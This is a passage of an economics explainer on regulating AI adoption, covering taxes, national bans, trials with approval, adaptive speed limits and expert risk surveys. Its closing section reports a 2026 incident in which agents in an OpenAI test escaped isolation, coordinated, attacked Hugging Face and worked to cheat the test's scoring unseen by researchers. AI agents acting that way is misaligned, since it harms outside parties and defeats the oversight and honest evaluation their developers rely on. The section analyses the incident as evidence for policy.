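Companies that break the prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). After about year 25, the platform in the example would gain more than 7 per cent of its output a year from adopting, net of its own expected losses. A yearly fine of 7 per cent of output would therefore stop deterring it about fifteen years before it should adopt. The fine would deter a real company more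 if the banned system were only a small part of its business, and less if the company expected to escape detection.

### A ban in one country

Acemoglu and Lensman model a single economy. According to Kellogg Insight, Rebelo and his colleagues note that their model also works only within one country, while software is used worldwide. The effect of a national ban depends mainly on where the damage occurs.

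If all the damage from using a technology stays in the country that uses it, a national ban works as well as it would in a closed economy. A country that keeps chatbots out of its schools protects its own pupils whatever its neighbours do. If people can learn how dangerous the technology is only by using it, the country may even benefit from its neighbours adopting early. In the two-period example with no withdrawal, waiting is then worth 8 if another country adopts and 0 if nobody does.

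The calculation changes when damage crosses borders. Suppose there are two such countries, they learn the truth through the passage of time alone, and half of the damage of 70 from each country's use falls on the other. The table gives the expected value to one country.

| This country's choice | Other country waits | Other country adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 8 | 1 |
| Adopt now | 13 | 6 |

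Each country gains 5 by adopting, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt and get 6 each, although both would get 8 if they waited. A ban in one country alone would leave that country 5 worse off and its neighbour 7 better off, a combined gain of 2. It is in a country's own interest to wait unilaterally only if at least 86 per cent of the damage from its use of the technology falls within its borders.

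A government that ignores damage abroad chooses its adoption date like a firm that bears only part of the harm. If half the damage in a sector with δ = 4 fell on foreigners, then at 2.6 per cent growth such a government would lift its ban in year 29, eleven years too soon for the world as a whole. An agreement between countries would have to correct this, as a tax does for a firm.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a national ban does not change the chance of a disaster, because the arrival rate does not depend on how much the technology is used. If the rate were proportional to worldwide use instead, a country with a fifth of that use could lower it from 5 to 4 per cent a year by banning the technology. The chance of a disaster within ten years would then fall from 7.9 to 6.6 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if some of the banned activity moved abroad.

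Large markets can extend the reach of a ban by setting conditions for foreign suppliers. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system on the Union's market, wherever it is based. An American company therefore cannot lawfully sell a prohibited system there. But the rule does not stop people elsewhere from using the same system, and a fake intimate image made abroad can harm someone in Europe as much as one made there.

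## Regulation when firms know more than the regulator

The taxes and bans described above assume that the government knows as much about the technology as the firms using it do. But a firm usually knows better than the government what the technology is worth to it. It may also disagree with the government about the danger, or learn things it doesn't share. Each of these differences can be a reason to limit how widely firms use a technology instead of taxing its use.

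### When the regulator misjudges the gains

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes with caps when firms know their own costs and the regulator does not. A tax sets the price of an activity and lets the firm choose the amount, while a cap sets the amount directly. As Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain his result in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cap is safer when the cost of one more unit hardly changes with the amount, because a small mistake in the tax then leads to a large mistake in the amount.

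The comparison also depends on how steeply harm rises with use. Suppose a firm using x units of a technology would gain either 12 − x or 8 − x from one more unit, and the regulator thinks these equally likely. At 4 units, one more does harm of 6. A regulator who plans for the average gain, 10 − x, will aim for 4 units by setting either a cap of 4 or a tax of 6 per unit. Under the cap, the firm uses 4 units in either case. Under the tax, it uses 6 units if its gains are high and 2 if they are low.

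If the harm from an extra unit rises by 3 with each unit in use, the best amounts are 4.5 and 3.5. The tax misses them by 1.5 units and the cap by 0.5, so society loses 4.5 under the tax and 0.5 under the cap. If that harm rises by only 1/3 with each unit, the best amounts are 5.5 and 2.5, and society loses about 0.2 under the tax and 1.5 under the cap. The two do equally well when the harm from an extra unit rises as fast as the firm's gain from it falls.

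A cap therefore suits harms that become severe only at large scale, such as false campaign material that matters only when it is widespread during an election. A tax that rises very steeply near the intended limit would work almost as well, because it acts almost like a cap.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

In Weitzman's model, the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues study a regulator who is unsure what the developer believes about the harm its technology could do to everyone else. Even prominent AI researchers disagree about this harm. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown.

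In the model, a developer has designed an AI system and can release it to some or all of the population in each of two periods. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm, and neither changes its mind merely because the other disagrees. Releasing the system in the first period may produce evidence about the harm, and the developer can withdraw it before the second period.

A small example shows why a tax goes wrong. Suppose a system is worth 10 a period when the whole population uses it, and the developer collects all of that as revenue. If the system is harmful, it also does damage of 100 a period to other people. Society puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, so it expects full release to do damage of 20 a period. This exceeds the benefit of 10, so society would rather not release the system to everyone at once.

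If the developer must pay for any damage after it happens and shares society's belief about the risk, it expects to pay 20 and holds back. But a developer that puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent expects to pay only 5, so it releases the system to everyone. By society's estimate, the release produces a net loss of 10 in the first period. It also reveals whether the system is harmful, which is worth 8 in the second period because there is an 80 per cent chance that society can keep using it. The total is −2, so society would have done better with no release.

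The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. This prevents the careless full release. But an optimistic developer also overestimates its chance of passing a trial, so it runs too large a trial. If it bears some of the damage itself, its optimism also distorts how it weighs that damage. To correct both mistakes, the regulator would have to charge optimists more than pessimists. But it cannot observe developers' beliefs, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism if asked.

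### Test first, then decide

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy that doesn't require the regulator to know what developers believe. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the system to a trial group. It then uses the results to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

How large should the trial be? Let x be the share of the population taking part and x^a the chance that the trial gives a clear answer, where a is between 0 and 1. Let V be the expected gain in the second period from knowing the answer, and c the expected net loss from releasing to everyone in the first. Society wants to make V·x^a − c·x as large as possible. If the two periods count equally, the best share is

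x = (aV/c)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, V is 8 and c is 10. If a is one half, the best trial covers 16 per cent of the population and has a 40 per cent chance of a clear answer. It costs 1.6 in the first period and brings an expected 3.2 in the second, for a net gain of 1.6. If the trial shows that the system is harmless, the regulator approves it for everyone. If the trial shows harm or gives no clear answer, the regulator orders it withdrawn.

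Every developer in the example wants to sell to at least 16 per cent of the population, so all of them sell exactly the permitted amount, whatever their beliefs.

The cap's advantage over charging in advance depends on how hard the harm is to detect. Suppose the regulator charges for the expected damage, and the developer is certain that the system is harmless. When a is 0.5, the developer would run a trial on 25 per cent of the population, and society would get 1.5 of the possible 1.6, so the cap is only slightly better. When a is 0.8, small trials reveal much less. The best trial covers about 11 per cent of the population, but the developer would choose 33 per cent, and a trial of that size would be worth nothing to society.

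In this model, at least a small trial is always worthwhile, however dangerous the system looks, because the first few participants provide a lot of information for very little exposure. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if every trial had a fixed cost, the regulator would refuse some systems without testing them. If release were irreversible, trials would be of no use to the regulator, who should then allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

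A more basic limitation is that the model judges every outcome by society's beliefs. If the optimistic developer in the example were right that the chance of harm is 5 per cent, immediate release would be worth 14.5 and the limited trial only 4.6. Imposing the trial therefore loses 9.9 if the developer is right and gains 3.6 if the developer is wrong. A regulator choosing between these two plans should impose the trial only if it is at least 73 per cent sure that its own estimate is the correct one. The developer's optimism might be wishful thinking, or it might come from months of work with the system.

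Users can also be too optimistic. If people know that a chatbot weakens their memory, they will pay less for it, which gives the developer a financial reason to care. That reason disappears if they overlook the effect, because the price stays high. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such optimism widens the gap between what developers do and what is best for society, but that trials with approval still work.

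Some developers limit release voluntarily. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. In the theoretical model, a developer limits release voluntarily only if it expects to bear enough of the harm, and the trial it chooses is larger than is best for society.

### When the developer cannot pay

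A company usually can't pay more than it has. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues model this limited liability by capping each payment at the revenue from sales in the same period. To study the cap on its own, they assume that developers and society hold the same beliefs.

In the example, the developer would then pay at most 10, even if the damage were 100. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, it expects to pay 2 and keep 8, so it releases the system to everyone. It would do the same if the chance were 90 per cent, because it would still expect to keep 1. The limit on what it pays removes its reason to be cautious, even though it agrees with society about the danger.

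Charging in advance works better but still fails in the first period. The regulator wants to charge 20 for full use but can collect only 10, so the developer earns nothing in that period whatever it does. Because a larger trial costs the developer nothing and makes approval more likely, the developer tests the system on the whole population. A cap on trial size avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the developer can pay.

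Compulsory insurance could also help by making the developer pay a premium before anything goes wrong. But insurers would have to be willing to sell it, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that large insurers have recently tried to exclude AI claims from company policies.

Guerreiro and colleagues favour taxes or liability when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree about the danger, and courts can trace the damage and make developers pay for it. The case for trials and approval is stronger when beliefs about the danger differ widely, or when damage is hard to trace or too large for developers to pay for. Guerreiro and colleagues place the European Union closer to trials and approval, and the United States, which relies more on lawsuits and existing law, closer to taxes and liability.

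### Why the 2023 version favoured liability

In November 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles published an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that recommended a different policy. In that version, the regulator requires a trial and makes the developer liable for harm, but does not require approval before release.

In the earlier model, no one disagrees about risk, but the developer also decides how novel its system will be. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects are less predictable. A regulator that controls only testing and release can stop a bad system from reaching the public, but the developer still has an incentive to design something too risky. Full liability alone solves this problem. If liability is limited, adding a compulsory trial gives the best outcome whenever a trial is worthwhile, and comes close otherwise, provided the trial is short compared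 with the time the system will be in use.

In the 2023 model, limited liability is enough after the trial because the trial reveals the harm exactly. A developer that learns the damage will exceed its revenue knows it will earn nothing, so it withdraws the system. In the 2026 model, the trial leaves some doubt. Suppose there is still a 15 per cent chance of damage of 100. The expected damage of 15 exceeds the benefit of 10, but a developer whose payment is capped at 10 expects to pay only 1.5 and goes ahead. The regulator therefore needs the power to refuse approval.

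The case for approval is stronger in the newer version partly because that version takes the design as given. A real regulator probably faces both problems, since developers choose what to build and also disagree with outsiders about how dangerous it is. Approval does not correct what developers choose to build, and liability corrects it less well when developers are optimistic. Using both approval and liability seems sensible, but neither version derives the best policy when both problems are present.

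### A firm whose learning nobody can see

The developers in the 2026 model disagree with the regulator but learn from the same public trial. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead considers a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator does not know what the firm will discover or how quickly, so it cannot calculate how the firm will respond to a given tax.

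For each possible policy, Koh and Sanguanmoo find the way of learning that would make the outcome worst for the public. They then choose the policy whose worst outcome is best. That policy charges the firm a fixed fee for taking part and no further tax, up to a hard quota.

Suppose a firm can develop a technology to a moderate or a large scale, and that once it has scaled up it cannot go back. The table gives the gains and losses compared with no development.

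| Scale | Firm, if harmless | Firm, if harmful | Public, if harmless | Public, if harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 10 | −10 | 10 | −20 |
| Large | 16 | −30 | 16 | −100 |

With a 20 per cent chance of harm, the firm expects a payoff of 6 from the moderate scale and 6.8 from the large scale, so it prefers the large scale. The public expects 4 from the moderate scale and −7.2 from the large scale. The best policy is to charge the firm a fee of 6 and forbid the large scale. If the firm learns nothing, it breaks even and the public gets 4 plus the fee, for a total of 10.

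No policy can guarantee the public more than 10 on average, because the firm might learn nothing. In that case the firm and the public together can get at most 10, and the firm will not take part at a loss, so the public can get at most 10. If the firm does learn something, it may stop before reaching moderate scale, but only once it is so pessimistic that the public would want it to stop too. The public therefore gets at least 10 on average, whatever the firm learns.

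The timing of the fee affects whether the firm continues when it should. Suppose the firm pays the fee of 6 at the start and then finds evidence that raises its belief that the technology is dangerous to 30 per cent. Moderate scale is still worth 4 to the firm and 1 to the public, so the firm should continue, and it does because the fee is already paid. If the fee were due only when the firm scaled up, the firm would stop, because the fee would exceed the 4 it stood to gain.

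The quota protects the public from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. The firm prefers the large scale if it puts the chance of harm below 23 per cent, but the public prefers it only below 7 per cent. Without the quota, a firm whose estimate falls to 15 per cent would therefore choose the large scale when the public would not want it to. If there were many more steps and the public's losses grew fast enough, the expected loss could have no limit.

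Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case for the public, the firm learns much as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, except that its growing confidence is always just high enough for it to continue. A tax that rises steeply enough removes this danger, and a quota is the extreme case of such a tax. A constant-rate tax doesn't remove it, because the firm will continue if the lack of bad news is reassuring enough to outweigh the tax.

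However, the quota also stops a firm that has very good news about the technology. If the firm discovered that the technology was harmless, moving to the large scale would be worth 6 more to the firm and 6 more to the public. The regulator can't learn this by asking the firm, because a weakly optimistic firm would make the same claim.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave liability out of their main model because harm may come too late to influence decisions now and firms may be unable to pay for it. They find that limited payments after the harm occurs would reduce the problem without removing it. When they also let the regulator learn, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's own belief, not with the firm's claims about what it knows.

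### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo let both the firm and the regulator learn from waiting as well as from use. The regulator no longer values revenue for its own sake, so the entry fee disappears. The best guarantee comes from a cap on scale that changes over time, which they call an adaptive speed limit. The firm may always go slower than the limit.

The regulator sets the limit by asking how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. To illustrate, suppose the figures in the last table are yearly amounts, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the initial chance of harm is 20 per cent. Suppose also that research continues whatever the firm does and, if the technology is harmful, would prove it at a rate of 5 per cent a year.

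Given only this public information, the firm would start at moderate scale immediately and move to large scale in year 13. A regulator acting for the public would allow moderate scale after about two years and large scale in year 40. If the firm could scale back after bad news, the regulator could allow large scale in year 24, when the expected gain first exceeds the expected harm. The regulator would wait another sixteen years because the firm cannot scale back.

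The dates hold only if no other news arrives. Suppose an unexpected warning arrives in year 39, and such a warning is five times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is safe. The regulator's estimate of the probability of harm then rises from 3 to 15 per cent, and the regulator should keep the firm at moderate scale for over three more decades. If research proves the technology harmful, the firm may never scale up again.

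The argument that this limit gives the best guarantee starts with the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better for the public than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more. If the firm always goes as fast as the limit allows, the public gets exactly what that plan would have given it.

The third step covers a firm that goes more slowly because of something it has learned or hopes to learn. In the model, the firm is always at least as willing to take risks as the public, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains. A delay that is worthwhile for the firm is therefore worthwhile for the public too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this by working backwards from the last period, since scaling up today removes the option of staying small tomorrow.

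This assumption about how much risk the firm will accept is reasonable for a company racing to sell a new product. It can fail where customers or the public receive most of the gains, because the firm may then hesitate, and a speed limit cannot make it go faster.

### A rule the regulator would keep

A policy announced today is of little use if the regulator will later want to abandon it. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the regulator still wants to follow it at every later stage. Koh and Sanguanmoo require that, at any point, the regulator cannot switch to a different policy from then on that would be at least as good for the public in every case and better in some.

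There are three ways to fail this test. A firm may change its behaviour now, hoping for easier rules later. The regulator may learn that some of the dangers it guarded against do not exist, and so lose its reason for a precaution. Or the technology may have grown so much that the regulator no longer gains by keeping its promise.

Other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee at the start. For example, the regulator could set the same limit and promise the firm a bonus for reaching it. But suppose the firm then receives mildly bad news and would stop early without the bonus. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than the public, the public would also want it to stop, and the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this kind of argument to show that, among policies with the best guarantee, the plain speed limit is the only one the regulator would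 always keep. Their proof requires a finite number of possible scales and covers policies that guard against uncertainty about both the firm's learning and its preferences.

The theorem establishes time consistency in this sense only for a regulator whose aims never change. A new government might care more about growth or less about the distant future, and would then choose a different limit.

### Measuring, enforcing and revising a limit

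A regulator can't cap a technology's scale without a way to measure it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest measuring the amount of computation used to train an AI model, or how widely a financial product has spread. These measures can miss part of the danger. If developers learned to get the same ability from half as much computation each year, models could keep getting more capable under a fixed cap on computation. A cap on the number of users would do little about a system that a few criminals could misuse.

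Enforcement is harder than in the models, which treat the penalty for exceeding the limit as infinite. In the last example, a firm that broke the limit in year 20 would expect to gain 41 compared with waiting until year 40. That gain equals almost five years of profit at the firm's permitted scale. A fine would have to exceed it, and be twice as large if the firm had an even chance of escaping detection. A firm with limited liability might be unable to pay, so a limit backed only by fines would have the same weakness as liability. The regulator would need to prevent the firm from scaling up, for instance by controlling its access to computing power.

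Keeping the limit up to date seems less demanding, at least when news arrives slowly. The table shows the public's expected payoff under different rules, discounted to the start.

| Rule | Expected value to the public |
| --- | --- |
| No limit | 44 |
| Permanent cap at moderate scale | 100 |
| Limit reviewed every ten years | 113 |
| Limit revised continuously | 114 |

Even a crude cap can provide most of the benefit by keeping the firm from operating at large scale in the early decades. Reviewing the cap only once every ten years loses very little. The loss would be larger if warnings were common, because a regulator that missed one might allow an expansion it could never undo.

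A regulator that relies on its own knowledge would impose the speed limit even if the technology were harmless and the firm knew this from the start. The public would then lose more than a third of what it could have gained. Better expertise inside the regulator would reduce that loss, as would tests whose results firms cannot hide.

Existing trial schemes are partly meant to provide this expertise. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, more than 50 regulators have adopted sandboxes for financial products since the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and American and German authorities use similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. They also cite legal work by A. Zarra that treats the AI Act's sandboxes as a way to narrow the knowledge gap between firms and regulators, an aim that fits the economic models well. But to act as a speed limit, a scheme must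 also give the regulator the power to hold firms back until the evidence is good enough.

A regulator can still draw the wrong conclusion from what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. That is a reasonable use of the evidence, but their earlier paper shows why it is risky to expand a technology because it has not yet caused a disaster. The same years without a disaster might persuade a firm to continue when the public would still prefer to stop.

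Firms may also influence the limit itself. Guerreiro and colleagues name regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape rules in their own interest, as a significant risk but do not model it. By the enforcement calculation, the firm in year 20 would be willing to spend almost five years of profit on persuading the regulator to lift the limit early. If the regulator can revise the limit at any time, the firm has a reason to keep trying. Fixed dates would offer fewer opportunities for lobbying but would also prevent the regulator from responding to a warning.

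## How the answer depends on numbers that are poorly known

A regulator using these models today would have to choose values for quantities that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates, discount rate and initial belief from outside evidence, but gave no source for the arrival rate, the chance of lock-in or the size of the damage. In their conclusion, they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameters.

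The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the calibration with 2.6 per cent growth. The dates come from the formula for L and apply only if no disaster or warning occurs.

| Change to the benchmark | First sector | Half of sectors | Last sector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| Initial belief 5% | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| Initial belief 10% | 12 | 25 | 32 |
| Initial belief 50% | 32 | 54 | 64 |
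| Arrival rate 2% a year | 13 | 37 | 51 |
| Arrival rate 10% a year | 17 | 27 | 32 |
| Arrival rate 20% a year | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| Lock-in probability 10% | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Lock-in probability 25% | 12 | 26 | 34 |
| Lock-in certain | 25 | 45 | 53 |
| Damages from 1 to 3 | 18 | 29 | 35 |
| Damages from 1 to 10 | 18 | 45 | 54 |
| Growth advantage 0.1 points | 40 | 57 | 65 |
| New technology 50% better at the start | 0 | 18 | 29 |

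Changing two inputs together widens the range further. With an initial belief of 5 per cent and a lock-in probability of 10 per cent, adoption should start in year 2 and finish in year 9. With an initial belief of 50 per cent and certain lock-in, it should start in year 41 and finish in year 75. Either pair of values would be hard to prove wrong.

Halving the initial belief has almost the same effect as halving the chance of lock-in, because the formula multiplies the two together. A higher arrival rate makes a harmful technology more dangerous each year, but it also makes each year without a disaster stronger evidence that the technology is safe. The second effect eventually outweighs the first, so the last sector should adopt in year 21 if a harmful technology takes five years on average to cause a disaster, and in year 51 if it takes fifty.

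### Where the 20 per cent belief came from

Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a median existential-risk estimate of "about 10 percent", citing AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey received 738 responses from machine-learning researchers and contains several figures that could fit that description.

Respondents to the survey gave a median 5 per cent chance that machines that outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. The median was also 5 per cent when they were asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It reached 10 per cent only when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI.

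Survey respondents gave a higher probability to a catastrophe caused by loss of control than to a catastrophe from any cause, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. AI Impacts explains that different respondents answered the two questions, so the difference may be due to chance. Respondents may also have found a specific story more believable than a general one. If Acemoglu and Lensman had doubled the answer to the general question, their initial belief would have been 10 per cent, and full adoption at 2.6 per cent growth would have come in year 32 instead of year 43.

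Newer survey results have moved towards the benchmark of 20 per cent. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median answer to the general question was still 5 per cent. The next survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Doubling that median gives 20 per cent, so the benchmark now has better support than when Acemoglu and Lensman chose it.

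That support is still fairly weak. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the previous round framed its extinction question. The doubling, which is supposed to cover lesser harms, remains a guess.

The median also does not show how much researchers disagree. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This adds little evidence, since the models have probably learned from the published surveys.

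A risk-neutral planner who trusted all respondents equally would use the mean, because expected damage rises in proportion to the probability. The mean in the latest survey is 18.3 per cent. Doubling that gives an initial belief of about 37 per cent. Adoption then starts in year 26 and finishes in year 55. Using the mean of the same survey answers instead of the median therefore delays full adoption by twelve years.

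### How soon a disaster would come

The surveys cover whether AI will cause a catastrophe but not when, so they cannot supply the arrival rate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years from each of 24 kinds of AI risk. For the worst category, dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance at 21.5 per cent on average if organisations carried on as usual.

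In the benchmark, the chance of a disaster within five years is only 4.4 per cent. It can be raised to 21.5 per cent in many ways, which lead to very different policies. If the arrival rate stays at 5 per cent a year, the initial belief has to be 97 per cent, and adoption should start in year 75 and finish in year 123. If the initial belief is 50 per cent, the arrival rate has to be about 11 per cent a year, and adoption should start in year 25 and finish in year 40, slightly earlier than in the benchmark.

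In the second result, the chance of a disaster before full adoption is 49 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the benchmark. The dates are still similar because an economy that got through several decades unharmed would have much stronger evidence of safety. A five-year forecast therefore cannot determine the adoption path by itself, because the path also depends on what the experts would believe after five years without a disaster.

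The experts were also judging a milder event than the model's disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20 per cent risk that AI would acquire the means to build dangerous weapons or do harm that might kill millions of people. But the study also counted a financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe. Such a loss is about a tenth of one per cent of the world's annual output, whereas a disaster in the model costs each locked-in sector between one and five times its output every year, for ever. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold, and that the averages summarise opinions rather than observed frequencies.

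Individual researchers have given more alarming forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, estimates a chance above 10 per cent that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the benchmark, the chance of a disaster of any kind over that period is 7.9 per cent. With the initial belief at 20 per cent, the arrival rate would have to be above 6.9 per cent a year to match his estimate.

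*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Even someone certain that AI was harmful would need to assume a disaster arrival rate of 40 per cent a year to reach that figure. At the other extreme, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3 per cent for the risk of extinction from AI this century. Doubling that figure, as Acemoglu and Lensman did with theirs, gives an initial belief of roughly 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent row of the table.

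### Damage and lock-in

Nobody has measured how much damage a sector would do after a disaster of this kind, and surveys about worry are a poor substitute. In the latest AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, 83 per cent of researchers considered the easier spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with only 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. If the harms researchers worry about most often would cost less than a sector produces, even the benchmark's lowest damage value, 1, is too high for many sectors, and those sectors should adopt earlier.

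Research on which sectors are at risk is slightly more useful. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. However, a sector can suffer damage without causing it. Keeping AI out of banking, for example, would not prevent AI-aided cyberattacks on banks. The model attributes damage to the sector that uses the technology, so a regulator would also need a ranking of the sectors where dangerous uses originate.

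There is even less evidence on the chance of lock-in. Many current uses look easy to abandon. The Los Angeles Times mentions agents that answer emails, edit documents and make sales calls, all of which people did until recently and could do again. That would support a lock-in probability well below one half, perhaps the 10 per cent at which full adoption comes forward to year 22.

But the probability in the model is the one at the time of a disaster, which may be decades away. By then, a firm may have no staff who remember the old method and no suppliers who still support it. If lock-in grows with years of use, a low figure measured today would make early adoption look safer than it is. A better test would be to ask organisations to run for a week without AI, record what fails, and repeat this every year.

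### What growth forecasts measure

The benchmark's growth advantage of 0.6 points comes from the bottom of McKinsey's 2023 range. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) also compares later forecasts, which range from 0.1 to 30 points of extra annual growth over the next decade. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the model cannot handle an advantage of 2 points or more, so it covers only a small part of that range.

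Acemoglu has made one of the most sceptical forecasts. MIT Sloan reports that he expects AI to perform about 5 per cent of tasks profitably within ten years and to raise output by around 1 per cent in total. That is roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, a sixth of the lower figure in his paper with Lensman. At that rate, adoption should start in year 40 and finish in year 65, because the new technology takes decades to become good enough to justify even a small risk.

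All these forecasts predict growth for the whole economy, which depends on how widely people use AI, but the model's input is the growth in the technology's own quality where people use it. If the whole economy gains 1 per cent from 5 per cent of tasks, the average gain in those tasks is about 20 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is an advantage of 1.8 percentage points a year, the higher figure in the published calibration.

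Acemoglu's forecast could imply either the slowest growth in the table or the fast case, in which adoption starts near year 9 and ends near year 59. The fast case fits the model better for the tasks that AI can do profitably. For the other 95 per cent of tasks, the new technology's comparative advantage, α, would be too small for it to be worth adopting yet, whatever its risk.

McKinsey's range has the same problem because it is also a forecast for a whole economy. A better estimate would come from comparing output in similar workplaces with and without AI, then measuring how quickly the difference grows as new systems appear.

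### Is actual adoption ahead of the best path?

In the benchmark, a fifth of sectors should be using the new technology by year 27. If a fifth of businesses already used AI, adoption might therefore seem decades ahead of schedule.

The two percentages measure different things. A business counts as an AI user even if it uses AI only to draft advertisements, whereas a sector in the model moves all its production to the new technology. If AI did a tenth of the work in each business that uses it, and those businesses were otherwise typical, it would do 2 per cent of the economy's work.

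The share of working hours assisted by AI would be a better measure of adoption. Portfolio reports that a panel of experts expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the median estimate among the public is 10 per cent. Even this measure overstates adoption in the model's sense, because a person who gets help from AI for an hour may still be able to do the job without it.

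Expected damage also depends on which sectors adopt first. The average damage in the safest fifth of the benchmark's sectors is 1.4. If the same amount of adoption were spread evenly across safe and dangerous sectors, the average would be 3, and the expected damage would be more than twice as large. Statistics on the number of users cannot distinguish these cases.

In the model, early adoption can also be right if the new technology starts out better than the old one. If it started 50 per cent better, about 12 per cent of sectors should adopt at once. Even if the two start equal in quality, a sector with a social damage of 2 should adopt at once if α is above 1.45. A firm that switches to AI because it saves a great deal of work may therefore be following the best path, and the firms to worry about are those that would gain only a little and could do a lot of damage.

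### Were the 2026 incidents warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack, mainly to work out how to cheat the test's scoring, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The OpenAI researchers running the test were unaware of the attack, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

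These events are not a disaster in the benchmark's sense, because they did not prove that AI is harmful or start lasting damage across the economy. If they had, every sector should have gone back to the old technology.

A better argument for calling the attack on Hugging Face a small disaster is that Acemoglu and Lensman's results also hold if each sector has its own disaster. The attack could then count as one for autonomous hacking agents alone, which would justify abandoning only this use of AI. But the use was a test, which a laboratory can redesign, and nothing suggests that the damage has to continue.

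The incidents fit the idea of a warning more closely. As with the near misses discussed earlier, their strength as evidence depends on how much more likely they are if AI is harmful than if it isn't. They look like strong evidence because hundreds of agents coordinated to get around their limits, as agents do in many accounts of how people could lose control of AI. But the agents were taking a hacking test in a poorly isolated environment, and agents that would never cause a wider disaster might have done the same.

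The choice between these views greatly affects policy. If a warning is twice as likely when AI is harmful as when it is not, it doubles the odds of harm at every later date, as if the initial belief had been 33 per cent instead of 20. Adoption at 2.6 per cent growth would then start in year 25 and finish in year 53. If the warning were five times as likely, the dates would be years 34 and 67. A ratio of two is easier to defend than five, given how much poor isolation explains, but nobody has a good way to estimate the ratio.

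Similar incidents at other companies should not each count as full evidence. Three independent warnings that each double the odds would together multiply them by eight. But if all three incidents happened because developers isolated their tests badly, the second and third add little evidence to the first.

No school or bank had to adopt AI for the attack to happen, which supports Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover dangers before a technology spreads. But a laboratory had to build powerful agents and run many of them at once, because a test with a single agent could not have revealed coordination among hundreds. Keeping AI out of dangerous sectors would not have prevented this discovery, but stopping all development would have. The incidents are therefore closer to learning by waiting when the choice is when to adopt AI, and closer to learning by use when the choice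 is whether to develop stronger systems.

### What a pause by a laboratory shows

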